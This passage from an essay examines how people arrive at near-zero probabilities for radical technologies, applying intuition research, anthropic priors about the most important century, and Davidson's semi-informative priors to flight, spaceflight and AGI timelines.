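Ruling out every design takes a different kind of argument. It requires either a law that no design can escape, as the conservation of energy is for perpetual motion machines, or an examination of all the designs. Newcomb's phrase "no possible combination" implied such an examination, but he didn't provide one. Narrower claims can last much longer. In the same essay, Newcomb warned against an old scheme for a balloon that would float because the air had been pumped out of a thin rigid shell. He wrote that no known substance would begin to resist the pressure, and nobody has yet flown such a balloon. People seldom retell sceptical calculations that held up, so the famous failures may not be a fair sample.

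## Why radical change seems too wild to expect, and the arguments behind the feeling

LeConte, Newcomb and Bickerton published arguments that a colleague could check and correct, but most people who dismissed flight or spaceflight did no calculation. They found the idea ridiculous, and would have given it a tiny probability if asked. Many people now react to AGI the same way. Such a reaction may be based on a sound argument or long experience, or it may have no basis.

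### How strangeness becomes a small number

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe attribute substitution, in which people answer an easy question in place of a hard one without noticing. When people hear that a student named Julie could read fluently at four, they guess that her university grades are about as impressive as her early reading, though the two are only loosely related. Someone asked how likely a flying machine is may likewise judge how strange it sounds, or how easily they can picture it. In 1850 it was easy to picture a man with home-made wings jumping off a tower and hard to picture a propeller driving a pair of braced, fixed wings, but this had little to do with the chance that someone would fly.

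Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, calls the habit of judging claims by how strange they sound the "absurdity heuristic". It is often a useful shortcut, because most absurd-sounding claims are false and nobody has time to investigate them all. But it can go badly wrong. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, a blog post discussing Yudkowsky's account, gives the example of a man who hears about evolution and finds it too absurd to consider further.

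In Yudkowsky's account, the shortcut fails when a person knows a law that should override it. Most things fall, but anyone who can calculate buoyancy knows that a helium balloon will rise. The shortcut also fails when good abstract evidence, such as statistics, contradicts the surface impression, and when the surface changes over the period of the forecast, as everyday life tends to do over fifty years. In 1913 American prosecutors accused the radio inventor Lee de Forest of fraud, partly because he had told investors that radio would carry the human voice across the Atlantic within a few years, which the prosecutors called absurd. Engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris in 1915.

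Yudkowsky thinks that over the last few centuries people would have forecast better by saying "I don't know" than by calling ideas absurd. That is hard to establish, since people remember the absurd ideas that came true and forget the rest. But we can treat a feeling of absurdity as evidence and ask how large its Bayes factor would have to be to justify a near-zero probability. Suppose that 95% of the technologies that failed to arrive had sounded absurd beforehand, and that 60% of those that did arrive had too. The Bayes factor against arrival is then 0.95 divided by 0.6, or about 1.6, which lowers a probability of 10% to about 6.6%. To lower it to 1 in 10,000, the feeling would have to be about 1,100 times as common among failures as among successes. Even if every failure had sounded absurd, only one success in 1,100 could have. Flight, spaceflight and transatlantic speech all sounded absurd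 and all arrived, so there would have to be more than 3,000 successes in total.

People can also arrive at a near-zero probability by mistaking their own ignorance for evidence that a change is far off. *Overconfident Pessimism* suggests that Wilbur Wright did this in 1901, when he guessed that flight was fifty years away. He was looking closely at the difficulties, saw no way around them, and concluded that a solution was remote. Not knowing how to solve a problem should instead widen the range of dates a forecaster considers, both earlier and later.

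The chance a forecaster gives to early arrival depends heavily on how sure they are of the timing. For example, two forecasters might both think a technology has a 50% chance of arriving within 50 years, but one is 80% sure that it will take between 40 and about 62 years, while the other is 80% sure only that it will take between 10 and 250. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the first forecaster gives the technology less than one chance in ten million of arriving within 20 years, and the second gives it about 23%.

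### When an intuition deserves trust

An intuition can still reflect real evidence that the person cannot explain, so a lack of stated reasons is not enough to dismiss it. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the signs became the basis of a training programme.

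Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying successful intuitions, and Kahneman had spent his studying errors, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Both conditions hold for an experienced fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse. Picking shares by instinct fails the first condition, because the price already reflects any reliable public cue. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same category as share picking, with practically no usable cues. They also warn that confidence is a poor guide, since it depends more on how consistent a person's information is than on how good it is.

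One-off technologies do badly on both counts. Someone who judged flight hopeless in 1850 would have waited 53 years to learn they were wrong, and nobody lives long enough to see the results of many such forecasts. Some features of development are regular, such as the falling weight of engines, but people can measure and extrapolate those, so they suit analysis more than instinct.

Technical experts have trustworthy intuitions about part of the problem. Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated", meaning that a professional can be skilled at one task and unskilled at a closely related one. An engineer who has tested dozens of wings may see at once that a new one will fail, but she has had no comparable practice in judging whether anyone will build a successful one within thirty years. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, had better intuitions about atoms than almost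 anyone alive. Yet in 1933, nine years before the first nuclear reactor ran, he said that anyone expecting a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine", as *Overconfident Pessimism* recounts.

Experience can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. A funder who turns down every absurd-sounding proposal has a milder version of the same problem, because the funder seldom finds out when a project that never got money would have succeeded.

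One relevant kind of intuition may meet the conditions fairly well. Investors and patent examiners meet many people who promise a revolutionary machine, and they often find out within a few years how it turned out. They may learn to recognise a fraud or a crank before they can explain why. But their intuition is evidence about the promoter, and only weak evidence about whether somebody else will succeed by another route.

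The sensible response to a strong feeling is therefore to look for the cues behind it, as the researchers did with the nurses. Klein's "premortem", in which members of a team imagine that their plan has failed and write down the reasons, may help. A reader of *Overconfident Pessimism* suggested that people who are sure a technology is far away could reverse the exercise by imagining that it exists in twenty years and explaining how it came about. Another reader replied that this had never given him a new idea.

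Sometimes there is a good argument behind the feeling. The same discussion gives travel close to the speed of light as an example of something we can confidently rule out for the near future. By the rocket equation, a hydrogen-oxygen rocket would need a mass ratio with nearly 3,000 digits to reach even a tenth of the speed of light. The calculation rules out only chemical rockets, but other people can check it and then examine other ways of reaching such speeds one by one.

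### Extraordinary claims and extraordinary evidence

People who find a forecast too wild often appeal to the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularized. As a statement about probabilities, it is Bayes' rule applied to a very low prior. But the maxim does not define "extraordinary". If the word means "very improbable given what we know", someone still has to show that the probability is low. If it means "unlike anything I have seen", the maxim restates the absurdity heuristic.

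Everyday evidence can also be strong enough to overcome a very low prior, as when a newspaper reports the winning lottery number. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) gives the example of dealing out a shuffled pack of cards. Any particular order has a prior probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but looking at the cards is enough to make us confident of the order we see.

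MacAskill contrasts this with a pack that comes out in perfect order, from the two of clubs to the last ace. A shuffled pack is as likely to produce that order as any other, but the dealer may have forgotten to shuffle. Even if dealers forget to shuffle a new pack only once in a million times, that explanation is overwhelmingly more likely. He calls a claim "fishy" when a mistake of this sort would explain the evidence much better than the claim does. Arguments about the distant future are open to this suspicion, because people can easily produce a persuasive argument for something false.

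### Karnofsky's calculation for the most important century

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), proposes a way to test the feeling that a forecast is too wild. Holden Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder that had commissioned long reports on the subject, and he says he first reacted to such forecasts the same way. He suspects that "too wild" usually stands for some simple view that makes the claim very unlikely. If a founder says her company will be the next Google, the simple view is that there are perhaps millions of start-ups and almost none of them become Google. Stating that view gives us a prior, and we can then ask what evidence distinguishes her start-up from the others.

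He himself saw a more than 10% chance that, by 2036, AI would be able to automate essentially all the human work that drives scientific and technological progress. He put the chance at about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If such AI arrived, he gave at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he gave at least a 50% chance that whatever took over could create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years. Two thirds times a half is about 33%, and half of that is about 17%. These figures are close to the two ends of his 15–30% estimate of the chance that ours is the most important century in history, in one sense or another.

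The simple argument against this is that there are many centuries and only one can be the most important. Depending on whom we count as human, people have existed for between 50,000 and about 5 million years, or 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all. If each is equally likely to be the most important, the prior for this one is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, as his own scenario allows, there are tens of millions of centuries and the prior is below 1 in 10 million.

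Karnofsky replies that these centuries are not alike. For most of human existence there were few people and technology hardly changed. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and in that time people have built computers and begun to explore the solar system. He thinks it reasonable to expect that our descendants will launch a galaxy-wide civilisation sometime in the next 100,000 years. If the probability is spread evenly over those 1,000 centuries, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance. A more cautious person might give it only a 10% chance in the next 10,000 years, which is again 1 in 1,000 for each of those 100 centuries.

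He concedes that this is still about 100 times lower than his own estimate, so he needs further evidence. Measured as a Bayes factor, the gap is somewhat larger than that:

| Prior for this century | Bayes factor needed to reach 15% | Bayes factor needed to reach 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1.8 million | 4.3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18,000 | 43,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 180 | 430 |

Six independent pieces of evidence, each favouring the claim by 2.5 to 1, would together favour it by about 240 to 1. Finding that much evidence is hard, but a person could do it with facts about AI. Hardly anyone could find independent evidence worth several million to one before the event, so most of the disagreement is about which row of the table to start from.

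The strength of the argument also depends on whether we count years or people. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, deBoer uses a popular version of it against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who believes he is living through the most important period in human history. The essay compares a 100-year lifetime with 300,000 years of human existence and puts the share at 0.33%. The correct figure is 0.033%, or 1 in 3,000, which would make the argument stronger. Counting people gives a much larger share, about 8%, because roughly 100 billion people have ever lived and about 8 billion are alive now. deBoer grants that more people are alive today than ever before, but thinks readers overestimate their share of everyone who has ever lived.

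A low prior for "the most important century" also does not imply a low prior for AGI, since AGI could arrive in a century that turns out not to be the most important. The chance that AGI arrives this century can be no higher than the chance that this is the most important century, divided by the chance that AGI would make it so. If the first is 1 in 1,000 and the second is Karnofsky's minimum of one quarter, AGI this century gets at most 0.4%. Someone who thinks AGI would have only a 1% chance of making this the most important century can use the same prior and still give AGI up to 10%. The prior therefore limits AGI forecasts most for people who expect the most from AI, and little for those who expect only a useful technology.

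### MacAskill's hinge of history

MacAskill develops the argument much more carefully, and his numbers are much smaller. He responds to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill calls a time more influential the more good we can expect a given amount of money or effort to do if it is spent directly at that time. He then examines the claim that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

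His prior comes from the self-sampling assumption, the principle that you should reason as if you were a random member of the population. If all you know about yourself is that you live in Scotland, the chance that you are one of the 100 funniest people there is 100 in 5.4 million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that you are among the million most influential is 1 in a million trillion. With only 100 trillion people to come, it is 1 in 100 million.

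Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of more than 10 million. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and that statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive". The case for a hinge of history consists of informal arguments about future technology, and he does not think they deserve millions of times the weight of a trial.

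MacAskill also finds the claim fishy. Suppose people who reason about their own era wrongly conclude that it is the hinge of history once in every 1,000 attempts. With a prior of 1 in 100 million, someone who reaches this conclusion has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. He gives reasons to expect such mistakes. Present events are more vivid than past or future ones, and people who want action on a danger tend to collect arguments that it is urgent. The Chinese statesman Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unify China in 221 BC, so the moment was important, but its dynasty fell about fifteen years later.

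Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes a long future. Parfit thought our time decisive largely because humanity might not survive it. Taking that possibility seriously means averaging over short futures as well as long ones, and the short ones dominate the average. If the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, a person has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people still to come. If there is a 10% chance of that, the overall chance is at least 1 in 77,000, which is about 13 trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion. Likewise, if there is a 10% chance that this century is the last, there is at least a 10% chance that it is the most influential of those that remain.

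The reply raises the probability only through futures that end soon. It therefore defends Parfit's worry about extinction, but does little to defend the hope, or fear, that people alive now will shape a civilisation of trillions.

*Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* offers a different reply. It argues that the surprising fact is how early we live, and that being influential is much less surprising once we know we are early. If a trillion trillion people are to come, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is about 1 in 10 trillion, but if such a future lies ahead, we already know that we are among them. If the most influential million people all live in that early group, our chance of being one of them is 1 in 100,000. The rest of the improbability in MacAskill's argument comes from our being so early, which he accepts.

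There are also ordinary reasons to expect early times to matter. A volcanic eruption could have wiped out a small early population, whereas no single disaster could reach a civilisation spread across many distant stars. Anyone who still can't believe that we are so early should conclude that the long future will not happen, or that we are mistaken about where we are, perhaps because we live in a simulation. Neither conclusion shows that the early period of a long history is unimportant.

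The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a prior that gives earlier people more weight, partly because extinction, or any permanent settlement of humanity's course, can happen only once. By counting human lives instead of years, he got a prior probability of 2.5% to 5% for a decisive event in the next century. MacAskill objects that the answer depends heavily on which group of people one starts from, and that the method would have placed the most influential people in the past. He thinks reasons for favouring early people should count as evidence, not as part of the prior. This choice makes little difference to the final estimate, as long as those reasons are counted only once.

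MacAskill accepts some of these reasons, namely that we live on one planet, that our civilisation is tiny compared with what it might become, and that technology is changing unusually fast. He says that someone who sees just a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should give at least a 10% chance to its falling within the present 10,000 years or so. Spreading that 10% evenly over 100 centuries gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance, which equals Karnofsky's revised prior. They still disagree about whether anything distinguishes this century from the next few dozen.

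By 2025 MacAskill had changed his mind about how soon AI might arrive. He told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he took human-level AI within three to five years "really quite seriously", and gave the speed of recent progress as a reason for his new focus. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Changing his view about AI does not amount to withdrawing the argument about priors. But evidence about the technology changed his mind, and it could hardly have done so if he had started with a prior of 1 in 100 million.

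### Steady growth or a long acceleration

A more concrete reason to find AI forecasts too wild is that economies do not change that fast. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries. Karnofsky says the AI he has in mind might imply growth of 100% a year or more. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky summarises, defines "explosive growth" as more than 30% a year. An economy growing at 3.5% a year, about the recent world rate, doubles every 20 years. At 30% it doubles every two years and eight months.

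World output has not grown by 30% in any of the last 200 years, and on that record the prior for explosive growth looks very low. But over thousands of years, growth has mostly sped up. Karnofsky points out that the economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. Another Open Philanthropy report, by David Roodman, fitted a curve to the long record and extended it, which gave explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

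A record of slow growth can lead to such an early date if each doubling of the economy is faster than the last. Suppose each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next three take about 75, 56 and 42, and the infinite series adds up to 400 years. The economy would then be infinite, which is impossible, so the pattern must break down at some point, but growth could become extremely fast before it did.

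Henry Adams, an American historian, had already tried this kind of extrapolation. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he started from the rate at which coal output doubled and in 1904 proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology. He later extended the law to human thought and calculated that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His prediction failed, which shows how sensitive the date is to the curve used, but this does not refute Roodman, who used much better data.

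Roodman is cautious about his own model, which does not fully fit a change as large and sudden as the industrial revolution. People have also had fewer children as they have become richer, which could slow growth unless machines replace the missing workers. Economists disagree about whether long-run growth has accelerated steadily or passed through several separate eras, each faster than the last.

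If we treat history as a series of eras, we can estimate how often a new one begins. The agricultural and industrial revolutions make two in about 12,000 years, or 1.7% per century. This rate is low but not near zero. It is probably too high, because the count begins with one of the two events. Counting from the first modern humans, 300,000 years ago, gives two in 3,000 centuries, or 0.07% per century. That lower rate applies today only if small bands of hunters were as likely to transform the economy in a given century as billions of people with universities are now.

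Davidson concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible. Growth can't continue at today's rate forever. MacAskill calculates that after 10,000 years of just 2% annual growth, the economy would be 10¹⁹ times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. But an eventual slowdown is very little guide to the next fifty years. The past two centuries of steady growth are most relevant to short forecasts, and Karnofsky says they make him particularly sceptical of transformative AI by 2036. Even for short forecasts, they are mainly evidence about AI's economic effect, since people could build AGI well before it showed in the economy.

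### What past hype shows

Another common reason people give a low probability is that they believe enthusiasts have promised human-level AI many times and have always been wrong. Karnofsky relies on a study of past forecasts that found only one main period of excessive expectations, from 1956 to 1973, and later writers often exaggerate how high expectations were even then. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the earlier disappointment. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that businesses could use for narrow tasks.

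Enthusiasts' false promises are a reason to ignore their forecasts, but not to push the probability of AGI towards zero. If enthusiasts always say that AGI is twenty years away, whatever the truth, then their saying it again is no evidence either way (a Bayes factor of 1), and a listener should stay at the prior. Failed attempts to build AGI do lower the probability, because they make it less likely that the problem is easy.

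Public mood can also differ from what forecasters believe. Excitement rose sharply in 2025 and fell back the same year. AI 2027, a widely read scenario from that year, described AI that begins to improve itself within a couple of years. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* reports that the scenario's writers expected a superhuman programmer about a year and a half later than in their story. If events run behind the story, that alone doesn't show that their forecast was wrong.

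Karnofsky objects more broadly that such reasons are too general. Most people who say their cause is hugely important are wrong, and most wild claims are false. But some people presumably will live in the most important century, and a rule of dismissing all such claims would mislead them. The rule is reasonable for deciding which claims to examine first, but someone who has already examined the evidence for a claim has better information than how often similar-sounding claims are true.

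### Sceptics of the explosion and of its speed

Some of the strongest sceptical arguments rest on specific obstacles to progress, not on how wild AGI sounds. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the idea that AI will improve itself faster and faster until it is far more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that its defenders have not supported well enough. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, some steps in research are hard to speed up, and computer hardware is approaching physical limits. He adds that large increases in computing power have tended to bring much smaller improvements in performance.

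Whether AI progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the speed at which it does research. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it arrives in three quarters of the time, and progress accelerates as in the example of the economy. If each takes three times as much research, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. Bottlenecks set a separate limit. If a tenth of the work cannot go any faster, speeding up the rest can make the whole at most ten times as fast.

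These objections are much more useful than a feeling of absurdity because a defender can answer them with measurements. They also don't rule out AGI, since AI could match people at almost every task without then improving explosively. Ord takes a similar position in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He thinks self-improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but he still finds one credible and wants governments to prepare for it.

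Other sceptics focus on what happens after the technology works. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this will lead to superintelligence. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the systems can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

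The history of flight gives some support to the idea that society adapts slowly. The Wrights flew in 1903, but more people crossed the Atlantic by sea than by air until the late 1950s. AI may well spread faster, since a company can deliver a program to a billion people without building airports. Still, someone who accepts the argument of Kapoor and his colleagues can consistently assign a high probability to AGI within ten years and a very low one to 30% economic growth in the same decade.

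## Setting a prior from years of failed effort

Some people give a technology a low probability because others have long tried and failed to build it, rather than because it seems strange. Newcomb argued this way when he compared flight with squaring the circle, and people now argue this way about AGI, which researchers have pursued since the 1950s. A run of failures is evidence, and we can calculate roughly how strong it is. By itself, it is far too weak to justify a near-zero prior.

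### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if you know nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the *n* days so far. The simple frequency is *n* out of *n*, or 100%, which is far too high an estimate after three sunrises. For a new machine, the simple frequency of success is zero until someone builds one.

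Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance *p* of rising every day, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. To see what follows, imagine drawing *p* at random between 0 and 1, and then drawing another random number for each day. The sun rises on a day if that day's number is below *p*. It rises on all of the first *n* days only if *p* is the largest of the *n* + 1 numbers drawn so far. Each of them is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of this is 1/(*n* + 1). In the same way, the chance of *n* + 1 sunrises in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing 1/(*n* + 2) by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the chance of another sunrise after *n* in a row:

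chance of one more sunrise = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After three sunrises this is 80%, and after 10,000 it is 99.99%. You get the same result by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days with a sunrise.

The rule also works for failures. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, another report for Open Philanthropy, applies it to AGI, with the added condition that the AI costs no more than a person doing the same work. He treats each calendar year as one trial, starting in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By 2020 there had been 64 trials and no AGI. Under Laplace's assumptions, the chance of 64 failures in a row is 1/65 and the chance of 80 is 1/81. The chance of 16 more failures after the first 64 is therefore 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI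 by 2036.

Davidson rejects this answer because, in 1956, Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within the first ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and people knew this at the time. The 64 failures since then have greatly lowered the estimate, but it started so high that it is still too high. The rule lowers the estimate only for failures and leaves out the doubts a sensible person would have had before the work began.

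The same fault appears in everyday cases. If a new building has stood for a month, Laplace's rule gives about an even chance that someone will knock it down within the next month. We expect it to last much longer because we know how long other buildings last.

The rule's result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first ten years drops from 91% to 83%. If a trial lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%. This happens because Laplace's rule assigns the first trial a 50% chance of success, however short the trial is.

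### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps the idea of repeated trials but lets the forecaster choose four inputs that Laplace's rule fixes or leaves unstated.

The most important input is the first-trial probability, 1/*N*, which is the chance of success in the first year of serious effort. Laplace's rule sets *N* at 2, but Davidson thinks it should be in the hundreds.

The more virtual successes a forecaster assumes, the less real failures lower that starting estimate. Laplace's two imaginary days contained one virtual success and one virtual failure. A forecaster who starts at 1/100 with one virtual success reasons as if she had already seen one success and 99 failures, so 100 real failures lower her estimate to 1/200. With ten virtual successes, it is as if she had seen ten successes and 990 failures, and the same 100 real failures lower her estimate only to 1/110. With a tenth of a virtual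 success, they lower it to 1/1,100. Davidson thinks the estimate changes too little with ten virtual successes and too much with a tenth, and prefers a value between a half and one.

The start date determines how many failures are counted. Davidson mostly uses 1956 but also tries 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. The last input is the definition of a trial, which can be a year, a certain amount of research or a certain amount of computing.

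With one virtual success, the arithmetic is simple. After *n* failures, the real and imaginary observations add up to one success in *N* + *n* trials, so the next trial has a chance of 1/(*N* + *n*) of succeeding. The chance of failing in all of the next *m* trials is a product of *m* fractions:

(*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*) × (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1) × … × (*N* + *n* + *m* − 2)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

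Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives

chance of success in the next *m* years = *m* / (*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

For AGI from 2020 to 2036, with *N* = 300, *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, which matches Davidson's figure. With *N* = 2, it gives Laplace's 20% again.

If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there have been no failures yet, the chance of success reaches 50% after *N* − 1 years of effort. A first-trial probability of 1/300, for example, gives a 50% chance of success within 299 years. The number of years is often easier to think about than the probability, and anyone who offers a very low prior can ask how many years of work they are assuming.

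Failures make much less difference to someone who started out doubtful. Davidson gives the example of a traveller in an unfamiliar country where it has not rained for ten days. If she first put the chance of rain on any given day at 1/2, she should lower it to 1/12. If she started at 1/50, she should lower it only to 1/60. In the same way, 64 years without AGI lower a yearly chance of 1/300 only to 1/364. Davidson concludes that anyone who gave AGI much less than 5% by 2036 must have been relying mainly on what they would have believed in 1956, before the failures.

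### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Nobody can measure *N* directly, so Davidson estimates how often things succeed in each of four reference classes and works back to the value of *N* that would produce each frequency.

He gives the most weight to technologies that experts consider feasible and that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. He lists 11 such successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, he assumes only a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which makes the first-trial probability about 1/300. A more optimistic assumption, 50% within 50 years, makes it about 1/50. He thinks it would be unreasonable to give such a field less than about a 3% chance in 100 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/3,000.

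Technologies that transform work and society are much rarer. Davidson assumes there have been two such transformations in history, and that they were more likely in years with more technological progress. On this basis he puts the yearly chance of another one today below 1/130. AGI is only one possible transformation, so its chance must be lower.

Davidson also considers applying his method to every transformative technology that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If there were ten, each with a high first-trial probability, the method would predict many transformative technologies within a decade. He expects the ten to produce fewer than 0.5 in that time, which gives an upper limit of 1/100 on the first-trial probability. If he expects fewer than 0.25, the limit falls to 1/300.

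The best data come from mathematics. The research group AI Impacts examined how long notable conjectures stayed open and found that an unsolved one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. But proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI, so Davidson gives this reference class the least weight.

He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. This range gives a probability of AGI by 2036 of between 1.5% and 8.9%.

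Davidson's 4% is the chance of AGI over the 16 years to 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an otherwise clear guide to the method, mistakenly gives it as his best guess for the first-trial probability, which is a yearly figure. A first-trial probability of 4% would have meant even odds of AGI by 1980.

### Counting research and computing instead of years

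A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since a thousand researchers can try more ideas in a year than ten can. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. If the field grows at a steady percentage rate, every year contains the same number of trials, and a faster-growing field has more trials per year.

American research as a whole grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, while the number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year in the two decades before 2019. At those rates, one year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years, so the 64 failed years count as about 159 and the next 16 as about 40. Putting these into the formula with *N* = 300 gives 40/498, or 8%, which is Davidson's central estimate for this definition. Faster growth increases both the past failures and the future attempts, but with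 *N* this large the future attempts matter more.

He also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. He estimates that this computing power grew by nearly 18 powers of ten between 1956 and 2020, and that in his more aggressive scenario it would grow by about six more by 2036. The 16 years to 2036 would then contain more than a third as many trials as the previous 64. His central estimate under this definition is 15%.

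Davidson's overall estimate is a weighted average of these models, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. It gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With consistently cautious inputs, the chance by 2036 falls to 1%, and with consistently aggressive ones it rises to 18%. These choices all rest on judgement, as he says repeatedly. Even the cautious estimate of 1% barely counts as near zero, and the central estimate of 8% is well above it.

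### What the method gives for flight and spaceflight

We can use the same formula to ask what a person in 1850 or 1900 might have concluded without knowing any engineering. For flight, a sensible starting point is about 1800, when Cayley had just begun working on fixed wings. That gives 50 failed years by 1850. The Wrights flew 53 years later. With *N* = 300, the chance of success within those 53 years is 53/402, or 13%. With *N* = 3,000, it is 1.7%.

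Spaceflight had no earlier trials to count in 1900, since Tsiolkovsky had not yet published his rocket equation and nobody was building a space rocket. The chance of putting a person in space by 1961 is then 61/360 (17%) if *N* = 300 and 2% if *N* = 3,000.

| First-trial probability | Success in first 100 years | Flight, 1850–1903 | Spaceflight, 1900–1961 | AGI, 2020–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 50% | 26% | 38% | 8.9% |
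| 1/300 | 25% | 13% | 17% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 3% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

The spaceflight figures may be too high, because they assume that serious effort began at once. If only half of the 61 years count, the chance is about 9% with *N* = 300 and 1% with *N* = 3,000. The flight figures may also be too high. In 1850 only a few individuals, rather than an established field, were trying to build an aeroplane, so the case for a first-trial probability as high as 1/300 was weaker than it is for AGI.

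Even so, these numbers are low but not near zero. To get a prior of 0.1%, a sceptic would need *N* to be about 53,000 for flight and 61,000 for spaceflight, which means believing that people needed more than 50,000 years of effort for an even chance of success. A prior of 1 in 10,000 for flight by 1910 would put the even chance at about 600,000 years of effort, roughly twice as long as modern humans have existed. Hardly anyone who said "practically no chance" can have meant that. Some may have meant that flight was impossible, but anyone who accepted the 13% and still gave only 0.1% overall would have to be more than 99% sure it was impossible.

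### Three thousand years of trying to fly

A sceptic might object that 1800 is a convenient starting point. People had dreamed of flying since antiquity, and some had jumped off towers with home-made wings. If we start the count in 1000 BC instead, there are about 2,850 failed years by 1850, and with *N* = 300 the chance of success by 1903 falls from 13% to about 1.7%.

After nearly three thousand years of failure, the starting estimate hardly matters. Someone who had given the first year a 50% chance would now put the chance of success in the next 53 years at 1.8%, which is still not a near-zero prior. To get down to 0.1% by counting failures alone, she would need about 53,000 years of failure.

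Davidson considers the same objection about AGI. People have always wanted to automate their work, so perhaps the count of failed years should start in 5000 BC. If every year since then counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 0.2%. He replies that ancient years should count for much less than modern ones because technology advanced far more slowly then.

He tries three ways of weighting the years: by world population, by economic growth, and by technological progress in the leading countries, using growth in French income per person as a proxy. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as only 168, 220 or 139 modern years, respectively. With *N* = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is between 2.7% and 3.1%, not far below the original 4.2%.

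The same adjustment restores most of the estimate for flight. If each year before 1800 counts for a tenth of a nineteenth-century year, the chance of success between 1850 and 1903 is 7.8% with *N* = 300. The tenth is only illustrative, but Cayley's measurements of lift helped later inventors far more than medieval attempts to fly from towers with feathered arms.

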